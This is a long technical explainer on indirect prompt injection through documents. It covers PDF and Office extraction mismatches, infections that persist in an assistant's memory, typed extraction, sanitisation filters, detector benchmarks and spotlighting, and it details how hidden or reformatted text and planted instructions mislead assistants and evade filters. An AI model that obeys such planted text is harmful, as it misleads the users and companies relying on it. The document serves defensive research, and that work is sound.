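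| What may remain | How to look for it | What the search may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The original | Search shared folders and email for the planted text | Earlier saved versions, backups and downloaded copies |
| Other carriers | Search the extracted text of files created since the original arrived | Copies that a model has reworded |
| Index entries | Check that searches no longer return the text once the index has updated | Separate indexes built by other tools |
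| Memories | Inspect the saved memories of people whose assistants read a carrier | Entries that repeat the false claim without the instruction |
| Decisions | Recheck work based on any draft made from a carrier | Altered figures that someone has copied elsewhere |

Contaminated files, memories and backups have to be removed together. If a contaminated memory remains after the files are deleted, the assistant can write the planted claim into a new document, and restoring an old backup can bring back a contaminated file. Matsuoka similarly notes that removing a malicious email leaves behind any memory an agent has already created from it.

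Searching for the planted words will not find every harmful document. A draft may contain halved figures without the instruction that caused them, and those figures look like any others. To catch the change, someone would have to compare them with accounting records that no assistant had altered. The same applies to a budget that merely describes the supplier as approved.

If the company kept a record of which sources went into each draft, investigators could start from the workbook and find every draft that used it, then every draft that used those. At four drafts per file, three rounds would give 4 + 16 + 64, or 84 documents to check, which is a lot of work but less than searching the whole company.

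Måløy argues that his attack breaks this trail. By the second session, the original file is gone, and the infected report looks like a colleague's work because a colleague asked for it. Filters on incoming email would not inspect a report created inside the company. Software could pass a warning label from each source to every draft made from it. Without such labels or a log of what each session read, investigators may never connect the second-quarter report to the market analysis.

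The company cannot delete a report from a bank's or an auditor's files, so it would have to tell them which figures were wrong. If finance has already ordered from the supplier, someone must check the order against the approval records and decide whether to cancel it, even if every copy of the note is gone.

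## Safe parsing: making the model read what people see

Keeping planted text out of the model's context takes far less work than tracing 84 documents after an attack. The earliest place to do this is the parser, the program that extracts a file's content. *Safe parsing* aims to give the model the same text a person sees on opening the file, and to let through only the kinds of content the task needs.

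Giving the model only the text that people can see would have removed the white text in Måløy's market analysis. It would not have removed the supplier's note, which is in an ordinary cell that anyone could read by scrolling far enough to the right. An analyst comparing prices needs numbers from the workbook, so restricting the content to numbers would have removed the note.

### Why display and extraction can disagree

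A PDF page stores its text as character codes. The font maps each code to the shape a person sees, and a separate table maps it to the letter that extraction software uses to recover the text. The table lets people search and copy text even when a font uses unusual codes. Nothing in the PDF standard requires the shapes and the letters to agree. If a file maps a code to the shape "R" but the letter "A", a viewer will show an R and many extractors will return an A.

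When the table is missing, extractors infer the text from the names of the shapes or from the raw codes, so different programs can produce different text. They also have to work out the order of the words, because a PDF can place them on the page in any sequence.

The problem is older than AI assistants. Thienpreecha and Subramanian cite PDF Mirage, a 2017 attack in which online services extracted different text from what readers saw. Liu and Ming (2026), in *Semantic Integrity Failures in Document-to-LLM Supply Chains*, systematically searched for such mismatches and found 25, which they sorted into four families.

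| Family | What a person sees | What an extractor may return | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced meaning | Ordinary words | Different words, taken from the letter table or from a text alternative meant for accessibility | 3 |
| Hidden text | Nothing, because the text is transparent, minute, covered or off the page | The hidden text, along with the rest of the page | 11 |
| Reading order | Columns that make sense read across | The same words in another order | 3 |
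| Font decoding | Correct letters, in a font with missing or incomplete information | Scrambled or foreign characters, such as "CAB" for "ABC" | 8 |

A filter that removes hidden text can help with only 11 of the 25, because the page is fully visible in the other 14.

Liu and Ming set two conditions for a faithful extraction. It is *sound* if it contains no important claim that is absent from the visible page or contradicts it. It is *complete* if it omits no visible claim whose absence would change the task's result. A claim is important if it would change the answer to a question or the facts in a summary, so a parser can drop a page number but not the word "not". White text breaks soundness. A parser that drops the footnote "prices exclude freight" breaks completeness, even without an attack.

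### Testing parsers and commercial services

Liu and Ming used a machine-readable index of the PDF standard to look for places where two reasonable programs might behave differently. They generated 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF software. The programs disagreed on 154 groups, including 72 where they extracted different text. Many of the disagreements had the same cause, and removing duplicates and unstable cases left the 25 mismatches. The search covered only part of what the standard allows, so there are probably others.

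The researchers then tested 16 parsers. Ten of these can also display a page, so the researchers compared each one's extracted text with its own display, which ruled out mismatches caused by an unfair choice of viewer. In all ten, the text differed from the display for at least some of the 25 mismatches tested. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest differences, with 9, and PDFium had the most, with 22. The six parsers that only produce text let through between 10 and 20 of the mismatches.

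To test the commercial services, Liu and Ming placed each mismatch in a realistic one-page document. Some documents were short news stories for the model to summarise. In one, the page described a library reopening after repairs, but the extracted text also contained an invented claim about the renovation. Other documents tested a single answer. In one of these, the page showed the review code LARK-27, but the extractor added three characters to the end.

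All of these test strings were false claims or altered answers, not commands. The results therefore show how often a model accepts text that the user could not see, not how often it follows planted instructions. A command could enter through the same mismatches, but the model might refuse to follow it. Training models to ignore instructions in documents would not have prevented these errors, because the test strings contained no instructions.

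The team tested seven services in March 2026 through their official programming interfaces (APIs), making ten separate calls for each test. They counted a service as exposed to a mismatch if the false text appeared in at least one answer. Every service was exposed to some of the 25 mismatches, ranging from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. In 1,260 control runs on the same documents with the mismatches removed, no service produced a false claim.

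Counting one success in ten calls is a lenient threshold, but it made little difference here. The false text got through at least once in 169 combinations of service, mismatch and task, and in 161 of those it got through in at least eight of the ten calls. This would be expected if the cause is a parser that treats the same file the same way every time.

An attacker needs only one mismatch that gets through and can combine several in one file, so the figure of 21 out of 25 does not mean that 84% of attacks on GPT-5.4 would work.

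### One model, several ingestion routes

The same model can receive different text depending on how the file reaches it. Each number in this table shows how many of the 25 mismatches got through.

| Model | Official API | Cloud host | Web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | not tested | 0 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | not tested | 18 |
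| GLM-5.1 | 14 | not tested | 14 |

Azure's version of GPT-5.4 blocked four mismatches that got through OpenAI's own API. Three used text placed off the page or shrunk almost to nothing, and the fourth used reading order. Replaced words and most font errors still reached the model.

Using a more capable model did not help by itself. Three Claude models of different sizes (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) were exposed to the same 15 mismatches, presumably because Anthropic prepares PDFs the same way for all three. Running a model locally did not help either. Liu and Ming found the false text in the model's context for 16 mismatches with Ollama and 17 with LM Studio, two popular programs for running local models.

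A company therefore learns little about its exposure from the name of the model it uses. It can test the route directly, because the mismatches also identify parsers. A four-page PDF containing four mismatches produced a different combination of outputs from each of the 16 parsers. A commercial service's own processing may make the result less clear, but the output still shows roughly which version of a page the model receives. An attacker with an account on the same service could run the same test.

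### Hidden and reformatted content in Office files

Office files, such as the supplier's spreadsheet, allow some mismatches between what a model reads and what people see that PDFs do not. Excel stores a cell's value separately from the rule for displaying it. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget total stored as 1,000,000 with a format that divides by a thousand, so the manager who approves it sees $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors that Li tested returned 1,000,000.

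It is not obvious which number is right. Accountants often use this format under a heading such as "in thousands", and then the stored million is the true amount. But a model that receives both the heading and the stored value could apply one to the other and report a billion. Passing on the displayed value avoids both errors, because the model then reads the same number and heading as the manager.

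Li tested ten extractors on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and found 31 places where the extracted text could differ from what a person sees. In 19 of them, at least one extractor returned content that a person would not see in the normal view, such as hidden sheets and rows. In the other 12, at least one extractor dropped visible content, such as a footer.

Rejecting every file with hidden content would stop a lot of ordinary work. In a sample of 917 real spreadsheets, 6% had text on a hidden sheet, 5% had cell comments, 5% had hidden rows, and 7% had a format that changed a displayed value. Of 312 presentations, 71% had speaker notes.

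Li then built five misleading files, none containing an instruction, and gave each to eight AI products ten times. A trial counted as a success only if the answer adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy. Of the 400 trials, 64% succeeded.

| Company | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, 100% | Antigravity, 22% |
| Anthropic | Claude, 80% | Claude Code, 24% |
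| OpenAI | ChatGPT, 40% | Codex, 82% |
| Microsoft and GitHub | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 80% | Copilot CLI, 86% |

Li attributes these differences to how each product reads a file. The comparison between the two columns is not exact, because Li gave the chat assistants only a bare request to summarise the file, while the agents got a prompt written for each document. Four of those prompts asked for a more specific summary, and the fifth asked for the total due on an invoice. The comparison among the agents is better evidence, since their logs show what they did. Codex and Copilot CLI relied on standard extraction, while Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the file and inspected its parts. Even so, the altered number format misled Claude Code in all ten trials. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because Li tested only one file for each kind of attack.

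A separate test supports Li's explanation more directly. Three current models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, received the extracted text from four of the files. All three gave the false reading every time, and they gave the correct one every time when the text came from a clean version. Claude Opus 5.5 also checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the check passed because the extractor had ignored the display format on those too.

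Li's proposed remedy, Prism, uses the rules in the Office file standard to work out what Excel or Word would display. It drops hidden rows, applies number formats and includes the footers that appear on the page. This takes about half a millisecond per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for a common extractor. But the standard does not fix the position of some elements, such as floating text boxes. When a file contains them, Prism has to render it with two different programs and compare the results, which takes about 12 seconds. About 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and almost all presentations contain such elements.

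Prism corrected all five attacks and another 28 files that varied the wording and location of the false content. It also flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents (2.6%), some of which did have text outside the visible slide. The person who reported these results designed both the attacks and the defence, and an attacker who knows Prism's rules could look for gaps in them. Li found one such gap, a line of half-point type that Prism's fast check did not classify as invisible.

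Prism would keep instructions in a supplier's hidden sheet from reaching the finance analyst's assistant. Instructions in an unused but visible column would still get through, because Prism is designed to pass on whatever a person could see.

### Reading from page images

Another way to match what people see is to render each page as an image and have the model, or a text-recognition program, read the image. Text that does not appear in the image can't reach the model.

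This method probably explains the zero for Gemini's web chat in Liu and Ming's results. They added harmless pages in front of the misleading one to see whether the protection held for longer files.

| Pages in the PDF | Mismatches that got through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 25 |
| 40 | 0 of 25 |
| 80 | 0 of 25 |
| 120 | 21 of 25 |

At 120 pages, the results looked like those of a service that extracts text. Liu and Ming suspect that Google switches methods to save money, since the cost of processing images rises with every page. They inferred this from the answers, without seeing the software. The user got no sign that anything had changed, so someone who tested the service on a short contract could reasonably but wrongly expect it to process a long one the same way.

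A company that processes its own files could use images for every page and accept the extra time and expense. Rendering a PDF and recognising its text took an average of more than 20 seconds on Liu and Ming's computer. Li estimates that text extraction is about a hundred times cheaper than having a model read rendered pages.

A middle course is to extract a document's text and also inspect the rendered page. Notion, an application for notes and documents, lets users choose the model that answers their questions. When Li imported the five misleading files, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the extracted text and gave the false reading every time. Grok 4.6 also had a model that can read images inspect the rendered document, and it resisted all five attacks. This test covered only one application and five files, but it suggests that inspecting the rendered page helps even when the text is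 extracted first.

Images work less well for spreadsheets. A sheet has no fixed page, so the software must choose which cells to show, and it is hard to add up a column accurately from a picture of 1,000 rows. A picture that stopped at the last column of prices would leave out the supplier's note only by luck. Images also don't protect against an instruction written in ordinary black type.

### Scanning files and comparing the two views

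Because processing images is slow, Liu and Ming also built a scanner that checks a PDF's internal structure for anything that could make the extracted text differ from the displayed text. It uses fixed rules, unlike detectors trained on examples of hidden text, and takes less than 0.3 seconds per file on average. It caught all 25 mismatches, which is unsurprising because they wrote each rule to catch one of them. They did not report how well it finds mismatches outside their list.

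The false-alarm rates are more informative. To measure them, Liu and Ming ran the scanner on 5,000 web PDFs and 4,722 academic papers, which they treated as harmless.

| Family | Web PDFs flagged | Academic papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced meaning | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

Alarms for hidden or replaced text are rare enough that a person could check each one, but the font rule would flag about 320 of the academic papers, too many to review by hand. A company could block files flagged for hidden or replaced text and send those flagged by the font rule to the slower image route, although nobody has tested this. The reviewers who accepted the paper noted that the rules cannot be tuned to trade missed attacks against false alarms.

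OpenDataLoader, a parser already on the market that advertises protection against hidden prompts, was less thorough. It removed tiny text and switched-off layers but let through 11 of the 25 mismatches. The service behind Kimi K2.6 usually dropped a whole hidden paragraph but missed a few hidden characters at the end of a visible line, which are enough to change a price or a bank account number.

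As a longer-term defence, Liu and Ming suggest that software extract the text, read the rendered page separately, and raise an alarm if the two differ. They neither built nor tested this for PDFs. Prism has a similar mode for Office files, which compares an extractor's output with Prism's own reconstruction of the display.

The hard part would be deciding which differences matter. Text recognition makes small errors, and two readings of an untampered page often differ in spacing or caption order. But a tool that ignored small differences would miss an "un" added in front of "authorized", which was one of Li's five attacks. Numbers, names and negations probably need an exact match, while the tool could allow small differences elsewhere.

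### Passing only typed fields

The supplier's note is visible, so a perfect copy of the sheet would include it. The finance analyst's task does not need a perfect copy. *Typed extraction* means deciding in advance which values a task requires and what form each must take, then passing on only those. For the price workbook, the company might define four fields:

```
part_number      must match an entry in the company's parts list
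unit_price       a number greater than 0
currency         EUR, GBP or USD
delivery_days    a whole number from 0 to 365
```

An ordinary program reads these four columns and checks every value. It accepts a price of 12.50 but reports an error if a row has a sentence in the price column. The program never reads the column containing the note, so the model receives a table of parts and prices with no mention of approval. As with a parameterised query, the program does not have to recognise hostile text, because no field could hold it.

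If the part number could be any text, a supplier could write a short instruction there, so the definition allows only part numbers from the company's own list. The program also has to choose between a cell's stored and displayed values. It could reject any price where the two differ, though some suppliers who use unusual formats would complain.

This works well for a workbook that arrives in the same layout every month. An agent that calls many different tools can't rely on someone having written a definition for each one. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, have the model write the definition itself, before it sees any outside text:

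1. The agent decides to call a tool, for example to look up a contact.

2. Before the result arrives, the model lists the data it expects, the format of each item and any limits on its value. To send an email, it might ask only for an address.

3. When the result arrives, the model extracts those items and discards everything else, including any instruction in the contact's "comments" field.

When a task needs a long passage, such as the body of an email that the user wants summarised, a second module gives the passage to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software can reject the passage or have the model remove the words that prompted the call.

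Yu and colleagues tested both modules on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office-style tasks in banking, travel, messaging and general work. They used three open models and three standard attack wordings. The table shows the results for the most effective wording, with parsing done before the second check.

| Model | Tasks completed with no attack: undefended | Tasks completed with no attack: defended | Attack success rate: undefended | Attack success rate: defended |
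|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

With the modules in either order, average attack success rates ranged from 0% to 0.34%. These averages count runs without an attack as zero. Leaving those runs out raises the top figure to about 0.46%.

The defence cut the share of tasks Qwen3 completed from 83.5% to 45.4%, and few companies would accept an assistant that fails at more than half its work. Much of the drop came from the second module, which often misclassified ordinary content as something that would trigger a tool. With parsing alone, and with the whole conversation available for context, Qwen3 completed 72.2% of tasks, and the most effective attack succeeded 1.2% of the time. For many uses that is the better choice, but Llama completed only 25.8% of its tasks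 in the same setup.

Yu and colleagues rely on the model to apply the format rules, so the model still reads the hostile text while extracting the data. The program that reads the price workbook doesn't have this weakness. The three attack wordings Yu and colleagues used were also standard ones, written without this defence in mind. An attacker who knew about the parser could write the planted text to target it.

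### False values and free text

A typed value can have the right format and still be wrong. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user wants to pay a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's email address and finds one that the attacker planted. The address is valid, so it passes the format check, and the agent makes no unexpected tool call that would reveal the attack. Similarly, the supplier could enter a delivery time of 5 days when the real figure is 50. Format rules catch only impossible values, so to catch a false one, the software needs another source to compare it with, such as the delivery dates of earlier orders.

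Some tasks cannot be reduced to fields. The legal department needs the wording of the supplier's terms to draft a contract, and summarizing a wiki page requires its sentences. If the note is in that text, a faithful parser will pass it to the model. The check for unexpected tool calls would probably not help either, because the note only contains an instruction to make a false statement about approval, which the model can do without calling a tool.

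Typed extraction can also leave out something the analyst needs. Suppose a remark in the workbook's "remarks" column limits a price to orders of more than 500 units. If the extraction skips that column, the budget would use the low price even for an order of 50. But passing the remarks to the model would again expose it to any instructions planted there.

The parser could instead report that it found text in columns it did not read, giving their positions but none of their contents. The analyst would then know to open the workbook. They would find the minimum order in the remarks column and, further to the right in a column that nobody uses, a note addressed to an AI assistant.

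## Sanitisation: removing planted instructions before they are read

After finding the note, the analyst could delete it and save the workbook again. *Sanitisation* uses software to remove or neutralise suspect content before a model reads it. The software can rebuild every file without its risky parts, hold back any file that looks suspect, or delete only the suspect passage. Because nearly all files are harmless, the choice depends largely on what each method does to harmless files.

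### Rebuilding files

*Content disarm and reconstruction* (CDR) is older than AI assistants. Companies use it to keep malware out of attachments, and it treats every file as hostile instead of trying to recognise attacks:

1. The software identifies the file's real format and takes the file apart into text, images, formulas, macros and other components.

2. It keeps the components on an allowed list and drops the rest, typically macros, scripts and embedded files.

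3. It writes a new file from what it kept.

An ordinary CDR product would not stop the supplier's note, because it is designed to keep text in cells. To remove more planted instructions, a company would have to also strip comments, metadata, hidden sheets and invisible text. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Barracuda gave similar advice in October 2026 after analysing phishing emails that contained hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. It recommended stripping hidden elements and invisible characters before an AI system reads a message, but said no single control would stop every variation.

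Each addition to the list of content to remove takes away something that somebody uses. Comments may contain a lawyer's objections to a clause. People who use screen readers depend on text descriptions of images, which most readers never see. Some invisible characters control how letters join in Persian and several Indian scripts. Rebuilding a file also invalidates any digital signature on it. A company can limit the damage by keeping the original for people and giving assistants only the rebuilt copy, but then an assistant could not answer a question about the lawyer's comments.

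### Holding back suspect files

A detector scores each file on how likely it is to contain a planted instruction. If the score is above a threshold, the software quarantines the file until a person releases or deletes it, so a single suspicious sentence can make a whole contract unavailable. The detector must also be able to read the file, and the attachment in Barracuda's sample email was password-protected.

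Quarantine is especially disruptive when no person reviews the alarms. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that stopped an agent whenever it raised an alarm. With no attack under way, a GPT-4o agent completed 67 of AgentDojo's 97 office tasks without the detector and only 7 with it.

### What CrackedPDFs measured

CrackedPDFs, the benchmark of hidden instructions published in July 2026, tests detectors on 29,322 PDFs. Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated them from 4,983 base documents, planting instructions in 9,774 of the PDFs and leaving 19,548 harmless. Some harmless files are matched to poisoned ones made from the same base document, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising a type of page.

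Their best detector combined the extracted text with evidence from the PDF's structure, such as text positioned off the page. On 2,919 files kept out of training, it correctly flagged 971 of the 973 poisoned files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right, and *recall* is the share of poisoned files that the detector catches. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

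```
precision = 971 / (971 + 78)  = 0.926
recall    = 971 / (971 + 2)   = 0.998

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.960
```

Flagging every file in this set would give a recall of 1 and a precision of one third, for an F1 of 0.5. Some of the other results look poor against that baseline. Two models that used only the PDFs' structure scored 0.502 and 0.651. PromptGuard, Meta's prompt-injection detector, received only the extracted text and scored 0.390, missing about three quarters of the poisoned files.

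A simple model classified every file correctly using only the extracted text and TF-IDF, a method that weights words by how distinctive they are. But the software that planted the instructions had wrapped each one in a fixed marker, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that words from the markers were among those the model relied on most. Real attackers would have no reason to include those words, so the researchers do not count the perfect score as a success. They removed the markers from the text they gave their own detector.

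They also do not claim that their own detector is broadly robust in real-world use. All the harmless documents were one-page files from 14 templates, and a single program planted all the instructions. The tests included no scanned pages and no attackers who adapted to the detector. When the researchers trained the detector without any instructions spelled out as acrostics, it ranked a file containing one above its harmless match only 42% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The tests also covered only hidden text, so they provide no evidence about a visible note like the supplier's.

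### When most alarms are false

A third of the files in that test were poisoned, but the share in a company's shared folders is probably far lower. Suppose 100 of 100,000 files are poisoned, and a detector has 90% recall and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless files:

```
true alarms          = 100 × 0.90       = 90
false alarms         = 99,900 × 0.01    = 999
alarms that are right = 90 / (90 + 999) = 8%
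```

Reviewers would have to open about 12 flagged files to find each poisoned one. Checking all 1,089 alarms at five minutes each would take 91 hours, and 10 poisoned files would still get through. The next table repeats the calculation with published error rates, on the generous assumption that they would hold for a company's files. PromptArmor, a filter described below, appears with two guard models.

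| Error rates from | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Best CrackedPDFs detector | 99.8% | 4.0% | 100 | 4,004 | 2% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 99.9% | 0.56% | 100 | 559 | 15% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 99.8% | 0.07% | 100 | 70 | 59% |

The CrackedPDFs detector's precision falls from 93% to 2% even though it recognises attacks equally well. Better recall would hardly help, because even perfect recall would add only ten true alarms to the first row. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct at 90% recall.

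A flagged file is more likely to be poisoned if it comes from a riskier group. If 1% of files are poisoned, roughly the share of resumes in which Zhang and colleagues' detector found hidden text, about 48% of the files flagged by the detector in the first row would be poisoned. A company could quarantine flagged files from outside senders and use a less disruptive response for other flagged files.

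### Deleting only the suspect passage

If software deletes only the suspect passage, a false alarm costs a sentence rather than a whole file. One method uses an ordinary language model as a guard. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, describe a filter that shares its name with the security company that tested Rovo. It works in three steps:

1. The software asks a guard model whether a piece of text contains a prompt injection.

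2. If the model answers yes, it copies out the planted words.

3. Ordinary code finds those words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them.

Accuracy varies widely with the model used as the guard. GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% of poisoned tool results in AgentDojo and flagged 0.56% of clean ones. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of poisoned results. After the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to its prompt, it missed 16% and flagged 11% of clean ones. The smallest model they tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results. When allowed to reason first, it instead missed 76% of poisoned ones.

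In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a filter, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that reads both the user's request and the outside text, then reproduces the text without the planted instruction. The filter needs the request because users sometimes want text that contains commands, such as an email titled "TODOs for the week". A version that was not given the request stopped every AgentDojo attack in the test, but only by removing every sentence that looked like an instruction.

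A filter that rewrites a document can introduce errors. Early versions of DataFilter sometimes deleted an instruction and then made up text to continue what remained. Wang and colleagues corrected this by training the filter on passages that ended abruptly. They measured task success but not whether the filter copied every figure correctly, which would matter for a price workbook.

In CommandSans, a filter from Das and colleagues, a small model labels each token by whether it is part of an instruction to an AI system, and the software deletes those that are. The filter keeps an email's request for its human reader to post an application form, but deletes a request for the reader's email assistant to forward bank statements. Das and colleagues trained the first version on 4,000 ordinary examples without attacks, then added synthetic attacks to the training data for a later version.

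Both research teams used AgentDojo with GPT-4o and the same style of attack, in which the planted text poses as an important message.

| Filter | Attack success rate: without filter | Attack success rate: with filter | Tasks completed with no attack: without filter | Tasks completed with no attack: with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, as rebuilt by Wang and colleagues | 42.2% | 2.5% | 81.4% | 72.2% |
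| DataFilter | 42.2% | 0.2% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| CommandSans, later version | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |

The last row comes from a different setup, so its figures can't be compared with those above it. Each task accounts for about one percentage point. CommandSans appeared to gain eight tasks, which may be variation between runs. PromptArmor lost nine tasks, partly because it deleted harmless text, but Wang and colleagues had to rebuild it without the original code.

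A filter that does well on one kind of content may do badly on another. On a test with questions about tables, the later version of CommandSans reduced the attack success rate only from 63% to 45%, while the first version reduced it to 11%. A company that chose between the two versions by their AgentDojo results might pick the worse one for its spreadsheets.

### Useful sentences that filters delete

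Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, look for sentences that conflict with the user's request. Their filter, SONAR, uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another:

```
alignment = P(request implies sentence) − P(request contradicts sentence)
```

SONAR scores each sentence in a document by whether the request implies or contradicts it. If the request is for a summary, a sentence giving a price scores near zero because the request neither implies nor contradicts it. A sentence telling the model to abandon the summary gets a negative score. SONAR combines this score with a measure of how strongly the sentence contradicts the request, and picks out sentences that differ sharply from the rest of the document. It deletes these, along with neighbouring sentences that seem to belong to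 the attack. When the researchers switched off the deletion of neighbours, one attack's success rate rose from 1.4% to 25.5%.

SONAR deletes at least one sentence even when it finds nothing suspicious, in case an attack has escaped detection. On clean inputs this lowered task performance by about 4 percentage points. Those inputs averaged only about two sentences, so the result is weak evidence about long documents. In a contract, the deleted sentence could be the one that limits the buyer's liability.

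Sanitisation is especially likely to damage a runbook, because a runbook consists mostly of instructions. The sanitiser in *VIGIL* (2026) deletes commands, words such as "must", and anything marked "PROCEDURE:" or "STEP 1:". Those rules make sense for the descriptions of software tools that it processes, but they would leave little of a guide to restoring a database. *PARSE* (2026) suggests, but does not test, that a tagger like CommandSans might similarly mistake "shall" in a contract for a command to an AI. Das and colleagues found that CommandSans removed little useful content on their benchmarks, but none of those benchmarks used legal documents.

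Fixed rules have the same problem. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses rules instead of a model, and one of them removes any claim that a payee's bank account has changed. That would stop a common fraud, but it would also remove a genuine notice from a supplier that had changed banks. Another rule matches the template that the benchmark uses to insert its attacks so, as with the markers in CrackedPDFs, the filter could do better on the benchmark than on attacks written by someone else.

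The filters would have a good chance of removing the supplier's note, since it addresses an AI assistant. They would be less likely to remove a false claim of approval, which contains no instruction. *PARSE* notes that nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of tagging works on attacks disguised as ordinary professional language.

### Scanning once or at every read

A company can scan a file when it arrives, each time an assistant reads it, or both.

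| | Scan once at ingestion | Scan at every read |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One scan per file, before anyone asks a question | A scan for every answer, while the user waits |
| Available evidence | The original file, with its fonts, positions and comments | Often only the extracted text, but also the user's request |
| Edited files | Need another scan after every change | The scan covers the current text |
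| Newer detectors | The company has to rescan stored files | The new detector applies to the next question |
| Instructions split across files | Each part may look harmless | The software can catch them if it scans the passages together |

Scanning text at every read can be cheap but too slow. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to an AgentDojo task. At that rate, filtering for 12,000 questions a year would cost about $6. But if an assistant retrieved 16,000 tokens for one answer, DataFilter might have to reproduce nearly all of them, which would take about 80 seconds at 200 tokens a second. A tagger such as CommandSans would probably be faster because it labels text without rewriting it.

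Filtering a file when it arrives avoids making the user wait later. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), software filtered each passage once and gave the same cleaned copy to two models, one that wrote questions and one that answered them. Filtering made the answering model less likely to follow planted instructions and kept most of the legitimate text. But DataFilter and SONAR both need the user's request, which is not yet known when the file arrives.

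A scan at ingestion has to cover both files from outside and files that assistants write, such as the infected report in Måløy's demonstration. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft inspects incoming mail and also describes safeguards that operate when Copilot reads a file.

An instruction split across documents is harder to detect. One wiki page might define a harmless-looking abbreviation, and another might tell the assistant to apply it. A scan at every read would still miss the combination if it checked each page separately, or if the assistant retrieved the pages at different steps. Thienpreecha and Subramanian recommend inspecting a PDF's structure at ingestion and adding further safeguards later, which is sensible because some evidence is available only at ingestion and some only later.

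### Måløy's inspection argument

Måløy's explanation of why Microsoft's mitigations failed amounts to a general argument against using a model to inspect text. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, the planted text enters the same context as the developer's rules and the user's request, so it has already influenced the model by the time the model evaluates it.

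Sanitisation has failed in tests. Datta and colleagues tested a defence in which one model paraphrases outside text before another reads it. In 82.7% of cases, the paraphrasing model carried out the planted task itself. DataFilter stopped nearly all the standard attacks but failed 83% of the time against an automated attack designed with knowledge of how the filter worked.

But a planted instruction can influence an inspection without controlling it. In 55% of AgentDojo scenarios, at least one of four attack wordings achieved its goal against a GPT-4.1 agent with no filter. When GPT-4.1 served as a guard against the same kinds of attack, it missed only 0.13% of the poisoned results. Shi and colleagues conclude that a model can be vulnerable to prompt injection and still detect it reliably. The guard has a separate context and a narrower task, and most of the test text targeted the agent,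 not the guard. Måløy's argument therefore applies most strongly to an assistant that checks a document while also using it to write a report, and less to a separate guard.

The argument does not apply to tools that never follow instructions. CDR software removes comments and a fixed-rule PDF scanner flags text positioned off the page, both regardless of what the text means. CommandSans and SONAR do process the attacker's words, but their models can only assign labels or scores, so an attacker can cause a wrong result but can't make them do anything else. Testers misled CommandSans by putting hyphens inside key words, so that the tagger missed a command that the assistant could still read.

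## Labelling untrusted text as data inside the model

*Labelling* marks the whole document as data and leaves the planted sentence in place, whereas a filter has to find the sentence to remove it. The supplier's note would still reach the finance analyst's assistant, but with a label showing that it came from a file. The software can add the label without understanding the document, because it already tracks which text the user typed and which text it fetched. Whether the label has any effect depends on the model.

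Any developer can label untrusted text as data in the prompt. Companies that train models can also teach them to respect these labels, or change the numbers that represent each word so that data looks different from instructions.

### Marks in the prompt

The simplest approach is to tell the model in the developer's rules not to take instructions from the document. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, found that this had almost no effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, then tried three ways of altering the document itself, which they call *spotlighting*. Applied to a harmless sentence from the supplier's workbook, they look like this:

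```
original      Delivery takes 12 days.
delimiting    <<Delivery takes 12 days.>>
datamarking   Delivery^takes^12^days.
encoding      RGVsaXZlcnkgdGFrZXMgMTIgZGF5cy4=
```

Delimiting puts symbols before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding rewrites the text in base64, a standard code that capable models can read. In each case, the developer explains the change in the rules given to the model and instructs it not to obey anything in the marked text.

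The researchers generated 1,000 documents containing variations of one attack, a command for the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised these documents without protection, the attack succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. Delimiters cut that rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about the documents, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

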